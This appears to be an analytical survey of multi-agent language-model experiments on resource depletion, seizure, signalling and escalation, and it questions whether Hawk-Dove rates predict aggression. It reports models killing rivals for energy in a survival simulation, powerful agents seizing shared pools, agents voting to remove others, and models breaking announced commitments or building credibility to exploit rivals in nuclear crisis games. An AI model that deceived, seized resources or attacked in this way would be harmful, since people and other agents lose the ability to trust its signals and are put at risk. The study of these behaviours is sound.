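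Matrix games can be just as sensitive to presentation, even when repeated runs give the same result. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), three of the four models ended every run of one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma the same way. Yet *MEMO* (2026) reports that the models' performance rankings changed across five descriptions of the same simple poker game, including a gladiator theme and a spy mission.

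So a Hawk rate should come from the same language, temperature and general instructions as the wargame it is meant to predict. Sonnet's Hawk rate is worth measuring in both English and Japanese. If the rate also fell in Japanese, it would reflect whatever makes Sonnet more restrained in Japanese in Touchent's game. If it stayed the same, it would miss one of the largest known effects on nuclear launches, however many times the matrix game was repeated.

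## Do language models deplete shared resources or seize them from others?

Language models often deplete resources they share, but only a few have attacked other agents to get more. Only attacking resembles playing Hawk, which means trying to take a prize from a particular rival at the risk of a fight. An agent that catches too many fish isn't taking them from anyone in particular and may not realise it is doing harm. A group can even ruin a shared resource while dividing it equally. There is therefore little reason to expect a model's Hawk rate to predict how well it looks after a shared resource. The rate is more likely to predict whether the model seizes resources from other agents.

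### How a shared lake runs out

Much of the work on depletion builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. In its best-known version, five agents, normally copies of one model, share a lake for 12 months. Each month they privately decide how many tons of fish to catch, then see each other's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fish population collapses permanently.

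Starting from a full lake, five catches of 10 tons leave 50 tons, which double to 100, so the agents can go on like this forever. With catches of 12 tons, the lake is empty in the third month:

| Month | Fish at the start | Total catch | Fish left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

Each agent ends up with 32 tons, compared with 120 tons over the year if they all take 10 tons a month. Even a selfish agent would want the lake to last, as long as it could trust the others to limit their catch. Overfishing is therefore a poor measure of selfishness, let alone of aggression.

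The fishery partly resembles Chicken. If one agent takes 20 tons, the other four can still save the lake by cutting their catches to 7.5 tons each. Their smaller catches reward the greedy agent, just as one driver's swerving rewards the other for going straight.

### Which models empty the lake

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with a mix of original and new models, running each a handful of times. They also tried two variations: a reminder about the effects of overfishing, and a story about a shared house filling up with rubbish. The table shows how many of the 12 months each group lasted on average:

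| Model | Fishery | Fishery with reminder | Shared house |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 | not tested |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 7.7 | 12 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 6.7 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1 | 1 | 12 |
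| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 1 | 11 |

In the ordinary fishery, three models lasted the whole year and the rest lasted two months at most. GPT-4o-mini was among those that failed. Its agents ended with exactly 20 tons each, so they evidently split the whole lake five ways in the first month. This looks more like a naive idea of fairness than aggression.

The rules also make an early collapse more likely, because the agents can't talk until after the first harvest. When Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent in a group with four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it overfished at first but cut back after the others explained the problem, and the group lasted all 12 months. Groups with three or four GPT-4o-mini agents collapsed almost immediately, because few fish were left by the time the agents could talk.

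One large catch in the first month can still empty the lake, even if every agent takes its usual share afterwards. One catch of 20 tons and four of 10 leave 40 of the lake's 100 tons, which double to 80. If everyone then takes 10 tons a month, the lake holds 60 tons in the third month and 20 in the fourth, when it runs out. Four GPT-4-turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini lasted 3.7 months on average, close to this prediction. The DeepSeek agents did better because they sometimes took less than their usual share. If all five agents take 6 tons each for one month, a lake of 80 tons recovers to 100.

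Japanese prompts made several models much less likely to launch nuclear weapons in Touchent's game, but barely changed how long models survived in the fishery. DeepSeek-V3 still lasted 12 months and GPT-4o-mini one month, while GPT-4o lasted 11 months.

### Poor foresight or greed?

These collapses may occur because the agents don't think far enough ahead. The reminder was a sentence added to the prompt to test this: if everyone took more than a certain amount, there would be less next month. With it, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and both Llama 3 models lasted the full year.

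GPT-4o's results suggest that the reminder worked as information about the safe limit rather than as a moral nudge. Its agents had been too cautious, averaging 71 tons each over the year, and the reminder raised this to 116. An appeal to restraint would be unlikely to make a model fish more.

Results from a shared-house version of the fishery suggest that models don't fail only because they don't know the safe limit. Curvo and colleagues kept the mathematics the same but asked agents to clear rubbish instead of catching fish, and most of the models that had emptied the lake now lasted 11 or 12 months. They suggest that the agents were more willing to cooperate to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. A simpler possibility is that the agents divided everything equally and dealt with it at once in both scenarios, which cleans a house but destroys a fishery.

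Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, made it possible to compare the models with a selfish agent that does plan ahead. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3 played households sharing an energy reserve for 24 rounds. Each household had to keep its own electricity running and couldn't communicate with the others. After using its own supply, it needed 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per round from the reserve, or 11 kWh for all four. The reserve's regrowth in each round was:

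regrowth = r × S × (1 − S/K)

S is the energy in the reserve, K is its capacity (60 kWh at the start) and r sets the speed of regrowth. Regrowth is fastest when the reserve is half full, at rK/4. When r is 0.733, this maximum is 11 kWh per round, exactly what the households need. In the harshest condition, r is 0.611 and the reserve can replace at most 9.17 kWh per round.

All three models kept the reserve at least half full on average when regrowth could match demand, but drained it when regrowth fell short. In the harshest condition, the reserve fell below half by rounds 5 to 7. Averaged over the whole run, it was 39% to 58% below the half-full level, depending on the model. At the start, each household needed to save only about 0.46 kWh a round, less than 5% of its nightly use, to close the gap between demand and regrowth.

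Selfishness alone doesn't explain the decline. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what self-interested households would do if they valued electricity in each round at a fraction γ of its value in the round before. With γ = 0.95, they would preserve the reserve. With γ = 0.90, they would let it fall to an average of 58% below the half-full level in the harshest condition, about as far as the worst model did. The households with the lower γ care less about the future, valuing electricity ten rounds away at 35% of its present value rather than 60%. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore compare the models to impatient optimisers.

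The models may not have considered the future at all. In the harshest condition, their requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times the maximum regrowth, or about 11.1 kWh per round, almost exactly the 11 kWh the households needed. On average, they seem to have requested what they needed each night without trying to take extra, and that was enough to drain the reserve. The prompt's instruction to limit how much they cut their own use may have encouraged this.

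### What happens when one agent has more power

Collapse looks more like greed when one agent can take as much as it likes. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) adapts an experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker ran with people. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. After each round, what they leave doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what is left at the end. An agent that takes $3 therefore earns $1 but costs all four agents 75 cents each, so it gains 25 cents overall. This makes a single round much like the Prisoner's Dilemma.

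In the equal version, all four agents choose at the same time and can take up to $30. A boss has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A king also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In the final version, the king also announces the size of the pool to the other agents and can lie about it. The table shows the percentage of runs that lasted all 12 rounds, out of five per model and version, along with how much the king took in the first round of the ordinary king version:

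| Model | Equal | Boss | King | King who can lie | King's first take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | $17.40 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | $25.80 |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% | $12.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | $60.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | $72.60 |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | $28.80 |

GPT-4o-mini sustained the pool in every equal game, although it had emptied the lake in GovSim. One likely reason is that Borah's payoffs explicitly reward agents for leaving something behind. But when GPT-4o-mini played as king, it took 96% of what the others had left, and the pool collapsed after one round in all five runs.

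GPT-4o-mini took almost everything even though Borah's tests show it could do the sums. He gave six models 50 questions on each of four skills. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time, and all six models correctly identified when restraint would earn more in the long run than taking the maximum at once at least 92% of the time. Taking almost everything also left the king worse off. It earned GPT-4o-mini about $25 in one round, while taking $15 and leaving $60 to regrow would have earned it about $20 in each of 12 rounds. Evidently, a model can correctly answer questions about managing a resource and still fail to manage it when it has the chance to take everything.

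In the original experiment, the average human king took $18.16, about the same as GPT-4o and far less than Llama or GPT-4o-mini. People played only one round, so they had no future harvests to protect and less reason to hold back than the language models did. Four of the six models still took more than people did.

Borah blames the collapses mainly on the most powerful agent, and across six models, the pool tended to run out sooner when the leader took a larger share (correlation −0.93). But the weaker agents often contributed. In the ordinary king version, they took more than an equal sustainable share in 64% of their choices with GPT-5, 68% with o3 and 100% with o4-mini. Borah says GPT-5's weaker agents reasoned that cooperation was futile against an unconstrained king. Taking the money before someone else can is closer to defensive defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma than to playing Hawk.

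The word "king" probably doesn't explain the behavior either. When Borah replaced the titles with neutral labels, GPT-4o-mini still took nearly everything and GPT-4o still sustained the pool in all five runs.

None of this shows hostility toward the other agents. Two people classified samples of the models' reasoning as cooperative or self-interested, with no category for wanting to leave others worse off. A king can also take everything without risking a fight, so even a king who does this isn't really playing Hawk.

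Leadership can help even when leaders can only persuade. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had agents in a version of GovSim elect a leader. The leader proposed a policy, but each agent still chose its own harvest. They report that elected leadership increased survival time by 128.6%.

### Laws, and votes to remove a member

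Models can also overfish or starve even when no single agent is very greedy. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) required each of the five fishers to eat 7 tons per round. A fisher that couldn't cover this from its catch and savings dropped out permanently. In some runs, agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them.

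Rehm tested eight models with five runs in each condition. When fish are plentiful, the lake can supply 50 tons a round and the agents need 35. In the scarcest version, it eventually supplies only 28. The first two columns of results show how often the group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving. The last two columns use an easier standard, whether at least one agent lasted 12 rounds, because almost every group lost members to starvation or collapsed.

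| Model | Plentiful, no laws | Plentiful, laws | Scarce, no laws | Scarce, laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 60% | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 60% | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
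| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |

Laws seemed to help when fish were plentiful, raising the average from 52.5% to 75%, but the increase isn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. They made little difference when fish were scarce.

With plenty of fish and no laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Large 3 both scored zero for survival, but for opposite reasons. Claude Haiku 4.5's groups overfished in every round and lasted only 2.6 rounds on average. Mistral Large 3's groups never overfished, and the lake lasted all 12 rounds in every run, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents were still alive at the end. The others starved even though the lake could have fed all five. A measure of aggression based on these survival scores would therefore rate the two models the same.

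In at most 1.08% of harvests, a single agent caught more than the whole group could safely take. Rehm contrasts this with the greedy overharvesting of the weaker models in the original GovSim study. The group's limit is a lenient standard, since an agent could take several times its fair share without exceeding it. But catches were fairly equal in most groups, which again suggests that depletion mostly comes from many moderate catches adding up.

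The laws also let agents take from each other by force, because a majority could vote to remove a member from the game. Removal leaves more fish for everyone else, and the victim can't fight back. At its lowest capacity, the lake could feed four agents, so removing one should in principle be enough. Yet of the 118 bills in the scarce version that openly named whom they would remove, 91 targeted two or more agents, and only one of those 91 passed.

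Agents were much more willing to remove someone indirectly. Rehm took a real law from one of the runs and edited it to remove an agent either at once or in a later round. The law won 8.3% of votes when the ballot named the victim and 54.7% when the removal came later and the ballot named no one. Two thirds of voters mentioned the removal when explaining their votes on the delayed law, so most understood what it would do. A Hawk choice is more like the vote on a named victim, because it openly targets a known opponent. A low Hawk rate might therefore be weak evidence of whether a model would support a rule that harms someone later.

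Allowing the agents to reason at length raised the share of runs with scarce resources that ended without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, but it didn't make the agents gentler. In all 11 successful runs, the group had removed members. Groups given a reserve of 100 units had the same success rate, but almost always succeeded by sharing the reserve out. Planning ahead can prevent depletion while also leading to more seizure.

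### Killing for energy

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation in which one agent can take another's resources directly. The simulation is based on Sugarscape, a 1996 model of a simple society in which agents gather food on a grid. Agents use energy every turn and die when they run out. They can gather more, share it, reproduce, or attack a nearby agent, killing it and taking its energy. The prompt includes these rules but no instruction to survive.

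At normal resource levels, only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked other agents. GPT-4o attacked only occasionally and shared a lot. Masumori and Ikegami plot these attacks over 1,000 steps but do not give an overall rate.

They then placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They repeated the test with one added sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate experiment, they ordered agents to fetch treasure from the far side of a deadly poison zone.

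| Model | Attacked | Attacked, told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed order to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 100% |
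| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 33.3% |

The sharing figures are from the version without the game sentence.

These percentages appear to come from only six trials each. GPT-4o probably attacks more than the five models that never did, because a difference of five attacks to none would occur less than 2% of the time if the models were equally likely to attack. The evidence on the two Gemini models is much weaker, since the same probability for them is about 18%. Six trials without an attack are also weak evidence that a model rarely attacks, because one that attacks 30% of the time would still have a 12% chance of that result.

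GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, although Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive. They also interpret GPT-4o's lower attack rate in the "game" condition as a sign that its aggression reflects a genuine survival instinct, but the poison experiment gives little support to the idea that a general survival instinct causes attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half of its trials but always obeyed the order to cross the poison. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to cross but never attacked.

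Unlike Hawk choices in Hawk-Dove, these attacks carry no stated risk of failure or injury to the attacker, so there is no equivalent of C, the injury penalty that makes yielding worthwhile. An attacker here also can't gain much. With no food anywhere, an extra 20 units keeps it alive for at most 20 more turns, although the agents can't be sure that no food will appear. GPT-4o's attack rate shows that it will sometimes kill when it is desperate and faces no stated risk, but not whether it would attack a rival that could hurt it.

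### Training in one game, behaviour in another

Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *You Only Align Once* that teaching a model to cooperate in a simple game can change how it behaves in a resource contest. They trained Qwen3-14B on examples of cooperative reasoning and persuasion from a team version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They then put 100 copies of the trained model in a version of Sugarscape where agents need both sugar and spice and must trade to survive. Another 100 agents used the original model, and all 200 were told to exploit others.

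The trained agents completed trades in 91.5% of their encounters, compared with 21.6% for the others. Among agents that died of old age or starvation, 85% of the trained group died of old age, compared with 13% of the other group. In this case, training that made a model more cooperative in a two-choice game also made it more cooperative in a richer setting. A Hawk rate would be useful to developers if changes in it predicted the direction of changes in richer settings in the same way.

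The two settings are more alike than they look, because choosing whether to honour a trade in this Sugarscape is itself a small Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents can't attack each other, so the worst they can do is break a deal. The training also taught the model how to argue for cooperation, not just to choose it more often. The result therefore doesn't show that training a model to play Dove would stop it from attacking.

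### Two models with opposite habits

The results of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in the fishery, the king games and the killing experiment show why a single "aggression" score would be misleading. GPT-4o kept the fishery going all year and preserved the pool in every run of the ordinary king game, but it attacked its starving neighbour in five of six trials. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month and took nearly everything as king, but it never attacked.

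Two models are too few to show that depletion and seizure are generally unrelated, and the circumstances also differed. No one was starving in the fishery or the king games, so GPT-4o may become violent when starvation threatens even though it is careful otherwise. GPT-4o would rank as more aggressive by number of attacks and GPT-4o-mini by number of excessive harvests, so their Hawk rates couldn't correctly predict both rankings.

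## What does a two-action game miss by leaving out signals?

In a basic Hawk-Dove game, both players choose at the same time, without communicating. Rivals in a real crisis usually talk for far longer than they fight. They issue warnings, make promises and move troops where the other side can see them, and any of this can settle the dispute before anyone attacks. A model's Hawk rate measures how often it fights when it can't send or receive such signals.

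### How a threat changes the best reply

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a player can gain by giving up its freedom to choose. A popular illustration is a driver in a game of Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. That driver can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash.

This works because Dove is the best reply to a player who is certain to fight. With a prize worth 4 and an injury worth −10, the committed player gets the whole 4 instead of the average of 1.2 at the equilibrium. But if both players commit at once, they get −3 each, so a commitment only helps if the other side sees it in time.

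A player who says "I will fight" can still yield. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't lower the sender's payoff or bind the sender to act on it. A player who plans to yield also has a reason to say "I will fight", because the player would gain if the rival believed it.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two ways leaders can make a threat more believable. They can tie their hands by doing something that will hurt them only if they back down, such as making a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking. They can also sink costs by spending money now, for example on a mobilisation, that they won't get back whatever happens later.

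Tying hands changes what the sender will want to do. Suppose backing down after a threat costs a. Against a fighter, the sender now gets −a by yielding and (V − C)/2 by fighting, so it will fight if:

a > (C − V)/2

With the payoffs above, the threat is credible if the penalty for backing down is more than 3. If the penalty is only 2, the threat is a bluff and the rival can safely ignore it.

A sunk cost lowers all the sender's payoffs equally, so it doesn't affect which action is best. It works as a signal by revealing how much the sender wants the prize. Suppose a rival doesn't know whether the sender values the prize at 4 or at 14, and will yield only if the sender mobilises. A sender who values the prize at 4 would give up at most 4 to get it. One who values it at 14 would fight if the rival didn't yield, for an average payoff of 2, so it would give up as much as 12 to win without a fight.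 If mobilising has a sunk cost of 8, only the sender who values the prize at 14 will do it, so the rival can tell which one it faces.

In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, though he acknowledged that this logic doesn't always hold in practice. Language models in experiments rarely face voters who punish them for backing down, and they rarely have to give anything up to send a signal.

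Cheap talk can still matter, but its role depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player whose promise to cooperate is believed still does better by defecting, whereas in Chicken (also called Hawk-Dove), a player whose threat to fight is believed does best to carry it out. Evidence that models cooperate by exchanging promises in a Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore of little use for predicting how they use threats in Chicken.

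### Attack or do nothing

The most direct test of whether messages prevent war between language models uses a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin had models choose between "attack" and "do nothing" for up to ten periods. Any attack ended the game and counted as a war. In the baseline version, two players didn't know how long the game would last and couldn't communicate. Other versions added public messages, added a third player or told the players the game would last exactly ten periods. Each of four models played each version 20 times, for 320 games in total.

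Chupilkin told the models only how the outcomes ranked. From best to worst, they were attacking a peaceful rival, mutual peace, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the rival attacked. A model that does nothing in this game is trusting its rival, whereas in Chicken it would be backing down.

The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war. Some of the individual rates follow from Chupilkin's pooled figures.

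| Model | Baseline | With messages | Three players | Known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 30% | 95% | 100% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| All four | 65% | 42.5% | 81.3% | 100% |

Gemini and GPT-5 Mini account for nearly all of the difference between the baseline and message versions. With 20 games per version, a difference as large as either model's would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. GPT-5 hardly changed, and Sonnet had no wars in the baseline, so messages could not reduce its number of wars.

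The four models rank in the same order with and without messages, but a tester who used only the silent version would have greatly overestimated how often Gemini and GPT-5 Mini go to war when they can communicate.

The results also depend on counting any attack as a war. About 49% of individual players attacked in the baseline and 26% with messages, so messages nearly halved the attack rate but cut the war rate by only a third. Adding a third player raises the war rate, partly because each game has one more chance of an attack. If players attacked independently and as often as in the baseline, the extra player alone would raise the war rate from 65% to about 71%. Most of the remaining increase comes from Sonnet, which had six wars with three players and none with two.

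Chupilkin also found that one-sided attacks made up 79% of wars with messages, compared with 48% in the baseline. He concludes that communication is especially good at preventing mutual first strikes. But much of the change follows from each player attacking less often, which makes two attacks less likely to coincide. If players attacked independently at each model's observed rate, about 66% of the wars with messages would be one-sided.

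### Peace before anyone had read a message

Almost all the wars began in the first period, both in the baseline (51 of 52) and in the games with messages (33 of 34). Players saw each other's messages only in later periods, so they made their first choice without having read any. This timing doesn't support Chupilkin's explanation that messages lowered the war rate by letting the models signal peaceful intentions and build trust.

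Games with messages had 18 fewer wars than the baseline games, and the whole difference arose in the first period. Each version had one later war. Messages could have prevented little after the first period, because 28 of the 29 baseline games that got through it without a war stayed peaceful to the end.

The existence of the channel, rather than anything the models said through it, therefore seems to have lowered the war rate. A player who knows it can talk later has a reason to keep the game going. Alternatively, mentioning public messages may have made the game sound more cooperative, or having to write a message that the rival would read may have discouraged an attack. Chupilkin prints only the baseline prompt, so readers can't check how he described the channel.

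These explanations would be easy to test. If the war rate stayed low when agents were told that messages would be delivered but none were, the messages' content would be irrelevant. Delivering messages before the first choice would show whether their content has an additional effect.

In one game, GPT-5 proposed that each side announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND" before attacking, which would rule out surprise. The rule was not binding, because nothing punished a player for breaking it. Proposals for rules like this make up 29% of GPT-5's messages, but that figure may mostly reflect the two games, out of 20 with messages, that stayed peaceful. A peaceful game produces up to 20 messages, while an immediate war produces only two.

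### Messages before a Hawk-Dove choice

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) includes a game with Hawk-Dove payoffs, which it calls Snowdrift. Two Doves get 3 each, two Hawks get 0 each, and a Hawk facing a Dove gets 5 while the Dove gets 1. The equilibrium Hawk rate is 67%. Four small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each played ten rounds against a copy of itself. In half the games, each player sent a one-sentence message before every round.

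| Model | Hawk rate, no messages | Hawk rate, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 8B | 50.4% | 19.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.0% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30.3% | 18.0% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 23.0% | 17.0% |

Without messages, Qwen was almost as aggressive as Granite, the most aggressive model, but with messages it was clearly the least aggressive. Four models are too few to say much about rankings in general, but Qwen's Hawk rate without messages would have poorly predicted how it behaves when it can send them.

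Qwen's 50% rate reflected alternation between fighting and yielding, not a moderate level of aggression. In 97% of its games without messages, both players switched actions every round, usually in step, so they both fought in one round and both yielded in the next. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the model may have avoided repeating its last action. Messages cut the rate of switching from 99.5% to 12.6%.

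The models don't seem to have used messages to threaten each other into yielding. Successful threats should produce more rounds where one side plays Hawk and the other Dove. Averaged over the four models, the share of these rounds fell from 27% to 18% when messages were allowed, while the share where both played Dove rose from 48% to 75%. The rise in mutual Dove play is surprising in theory, because either player could get 5 instead of 3 by switching to Hawk.

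Lorè and colleagues tested whether the content of a message mattered or just the presence of text. They replayed choices from all four of their games, keeping the history the same but changing the current message. Their control text included the sentence "The sky is blue." For Qwen, the partner's real message lowered the expected rate of switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message, and the irrelevant text lowered it by 7.4 points. For Falcon, the two had about the same effect. But when the irrelevant text was presented as a message from the partner, all four models switched more. The models were evidently sensitive to both content and presentation, though the test measured how steady their choices were rather than how aggressive.

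Talk also has very different effects in other games. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four models exchanged one-word messages in a Stag Hunt, where everyone does best if all cooperate but a lone cooperator loses out. Cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7%. A promise is easy to believe in this game because a player who expects the others to cooperate does best by cooperating too.

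Madmoun and Lahlou then tried a game in which players contribute to a shared fund and can pay to punish each other. When the game multiplied contributions by 1.6, messages raised the contribution rate from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184 to 128 tokens because players who signalled cooperation were exploited and punished. With a multiplier of 4, messages raised both contributions and payoffs. Evidence that messages make a model more peaceful in one game is therefore not enough to predict their effect in another.

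### Do models do what they announce?

A threat or promise is useful to a rival only if it helps predict what the sender will do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games with groups of three to five players. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked it to choose an action privately. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

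This doesn't show that the models habitually lie. Shi and colleagues chose the announcements for the models and told them to maximise their own payoff. Three of the games also had six possible actions, so a model choosing at random would break its announcement five times out of six.

Some departures were also harmless. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, which resembles Chicken with more players, everyone loses $5 if nobody volunteers. Otherwise, volunteers get nothing and everyone else gets $1. If three players have all announced that they will volunteer, one of them can drop out without hurting the rest. Models took opportunities to gain without harming the group 73% of the time on average, but took those that harmed the group only 38% of the time.

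In Payne's nuclear crises, the models wrote their own signals. Claude and GPT-5.2 then did what they had announced in 72–75% of cases, while Gemini did so in 50%. Gemini 3 Flash was the least reliable model in both studies. That could reflect a stable trait, but with three companies' models to compare, the same company's model would come last in both studies by chance a third of the time.

Claude's average hides a large difference between low and high stakes (a tactical nuclear strike is 450 on Payne's scale):

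| Claude's action on Payne's scale | Matched its signal | Milder than its signal | More aggressive than its signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

The three match rates are consistent with Claude's overall rate only if about four fifths of its actions were below 200. Claude therefore appears reliable mostly because of turns when the stakes were low. In one game, it signalled nuclear posturing (175) and then made a strategic nuclear threat (850).

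Payne concludes that Claude deliberately built trust at low stakes and exploited it later. The table probably overstates the evidence for this, because it groups turns by the action Claude took. An action above 500 can be milder than its signal only if the signal was even higher, and there isn't much room above 500. Even a model that picked its signals and actions at random would tend to exceed its signals when its actions were extreme. Grouping the turns by signal would be more useful, because it would show what Claude usually does after a mild signal, which is what a rival needs to predict.

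### Reputation and surprise

Signals in Payne's simulation seem to matter mainly through reputation. Both sides choose at the same time, so a signal apparently can affect only what the rival expects on later turns. Opponents rated Claude and GPT-5.2 "highly credible" about half the time, and Gemini 21% of the time.

A reputation for honesty didn't always protect a model. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 signalled restraint and then showed it, so its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. This consistency made its passivity credible, whereas Schelling's theory is mostly about credible threats. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its no-deadline games against other models.

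Payne's most dramatic example of deception is less clear than it looks, because GPT-5.2 chose the action it had signalled. On turn 18 of a game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 signalled 350 but chose only 80, a conventional operation. On turn 19, it signalled and chose 725, an expanded nuclear campaign, and a random accident raised that to 1,000, all-out nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, based on GPT-5.2's earlier bluffs. Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for not following through.

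Gemini treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, Claude in 14%, and GPT-5.2 in none. This fits Schelling's idea that a player can gain by seeming irrational, because a rival can't count on that player to back down. Some of this language may come from the role of State Beta's unpredictable premier, since Claude also described itself as unpredictable when it played Beta.

Payne also argues that credibility can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, both sides rated each other highly credible, and the game lasted seven turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 were equally credible to each other, but their game lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling. Each pairing played only one game, and the scenarios differed, so it's impossible to tell what credibility contributed. The effect may depend on whether a model is credibly aggressive or credibly restrained.

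### The same Hawk rate with different words

Two models with the same Hawk rate can be very different to deal with. Suppose both play Hawk 40% of the time in the earlier game with a prize of 4 and a cost of 10, but one always announces its move truthfully and the other's announcements are unrelated to its moves.

A rival that trusts the truthful model can yield when the model announces Hawk and play Hawk when the model announces Dove, so they never fight. The rival averages 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and the truthful model averages 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Against the other model, a rival can only guess. If it also plays Hawk 40% of the time, they fight in 16% of rounds and average 1.2 each.

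A tester could detect this difference by adding a one-line announcement to Chicken and recording how often the model plays Hawk after announcing Hawk and after announcing Dove. The truthful model's rates would be 100% and 0%, while the other model's would both be 40%. A model that often played Hawk after announcing Dove would be the most worrying, since its rivals might not prepare for aggression.

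Reputation is harder to measure because doing so requires repeated play against a rival that remembers earlier rounds. Affonso's ten-round games include a history of moves but no announcements, so a rival can learn how often a model fights but not whether it acts as it announced it would.

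## What changes when escalation comes in small steps?

In a Hawk-Dove game, a player chooses once, knowing the full damage a fight would do. In a crisis, rivals usually move toward a fight in small steps. The escalation ladder in Herman Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965) had 44 rungs, and Payne adapted it into his list of 30 options. Kahn also described thresholds and firebreaks, lines on the ladder where the two sides might stop. A model that plays Dove in Hawk-Dove could still end up in the same kind of fight one rung at a time, if each rung seems only slightly worse than the last.

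### How small steps add up to a large loss

The dollar auction, a game the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971, shows how escalation can happen in small steps. Players bid for a dollar. The highest bidder gets it, but the two highest bidders both pay what they bid.

*Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games* (2011) uses a version in which two players take turns and each bid costs another $1. Suppose the prize is worth v and a player has already bid n dollars. Quitting leaves that player with −n. Bidding once more gives v − (n + 1) if the rival then quits, and −(n + 1) if the rival stays in and the player gives up at the next turn. If the rival quits with probability q, another bid is better than quitting when:

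qv − (n + 1) > −n, which simplifies to q > 1/v

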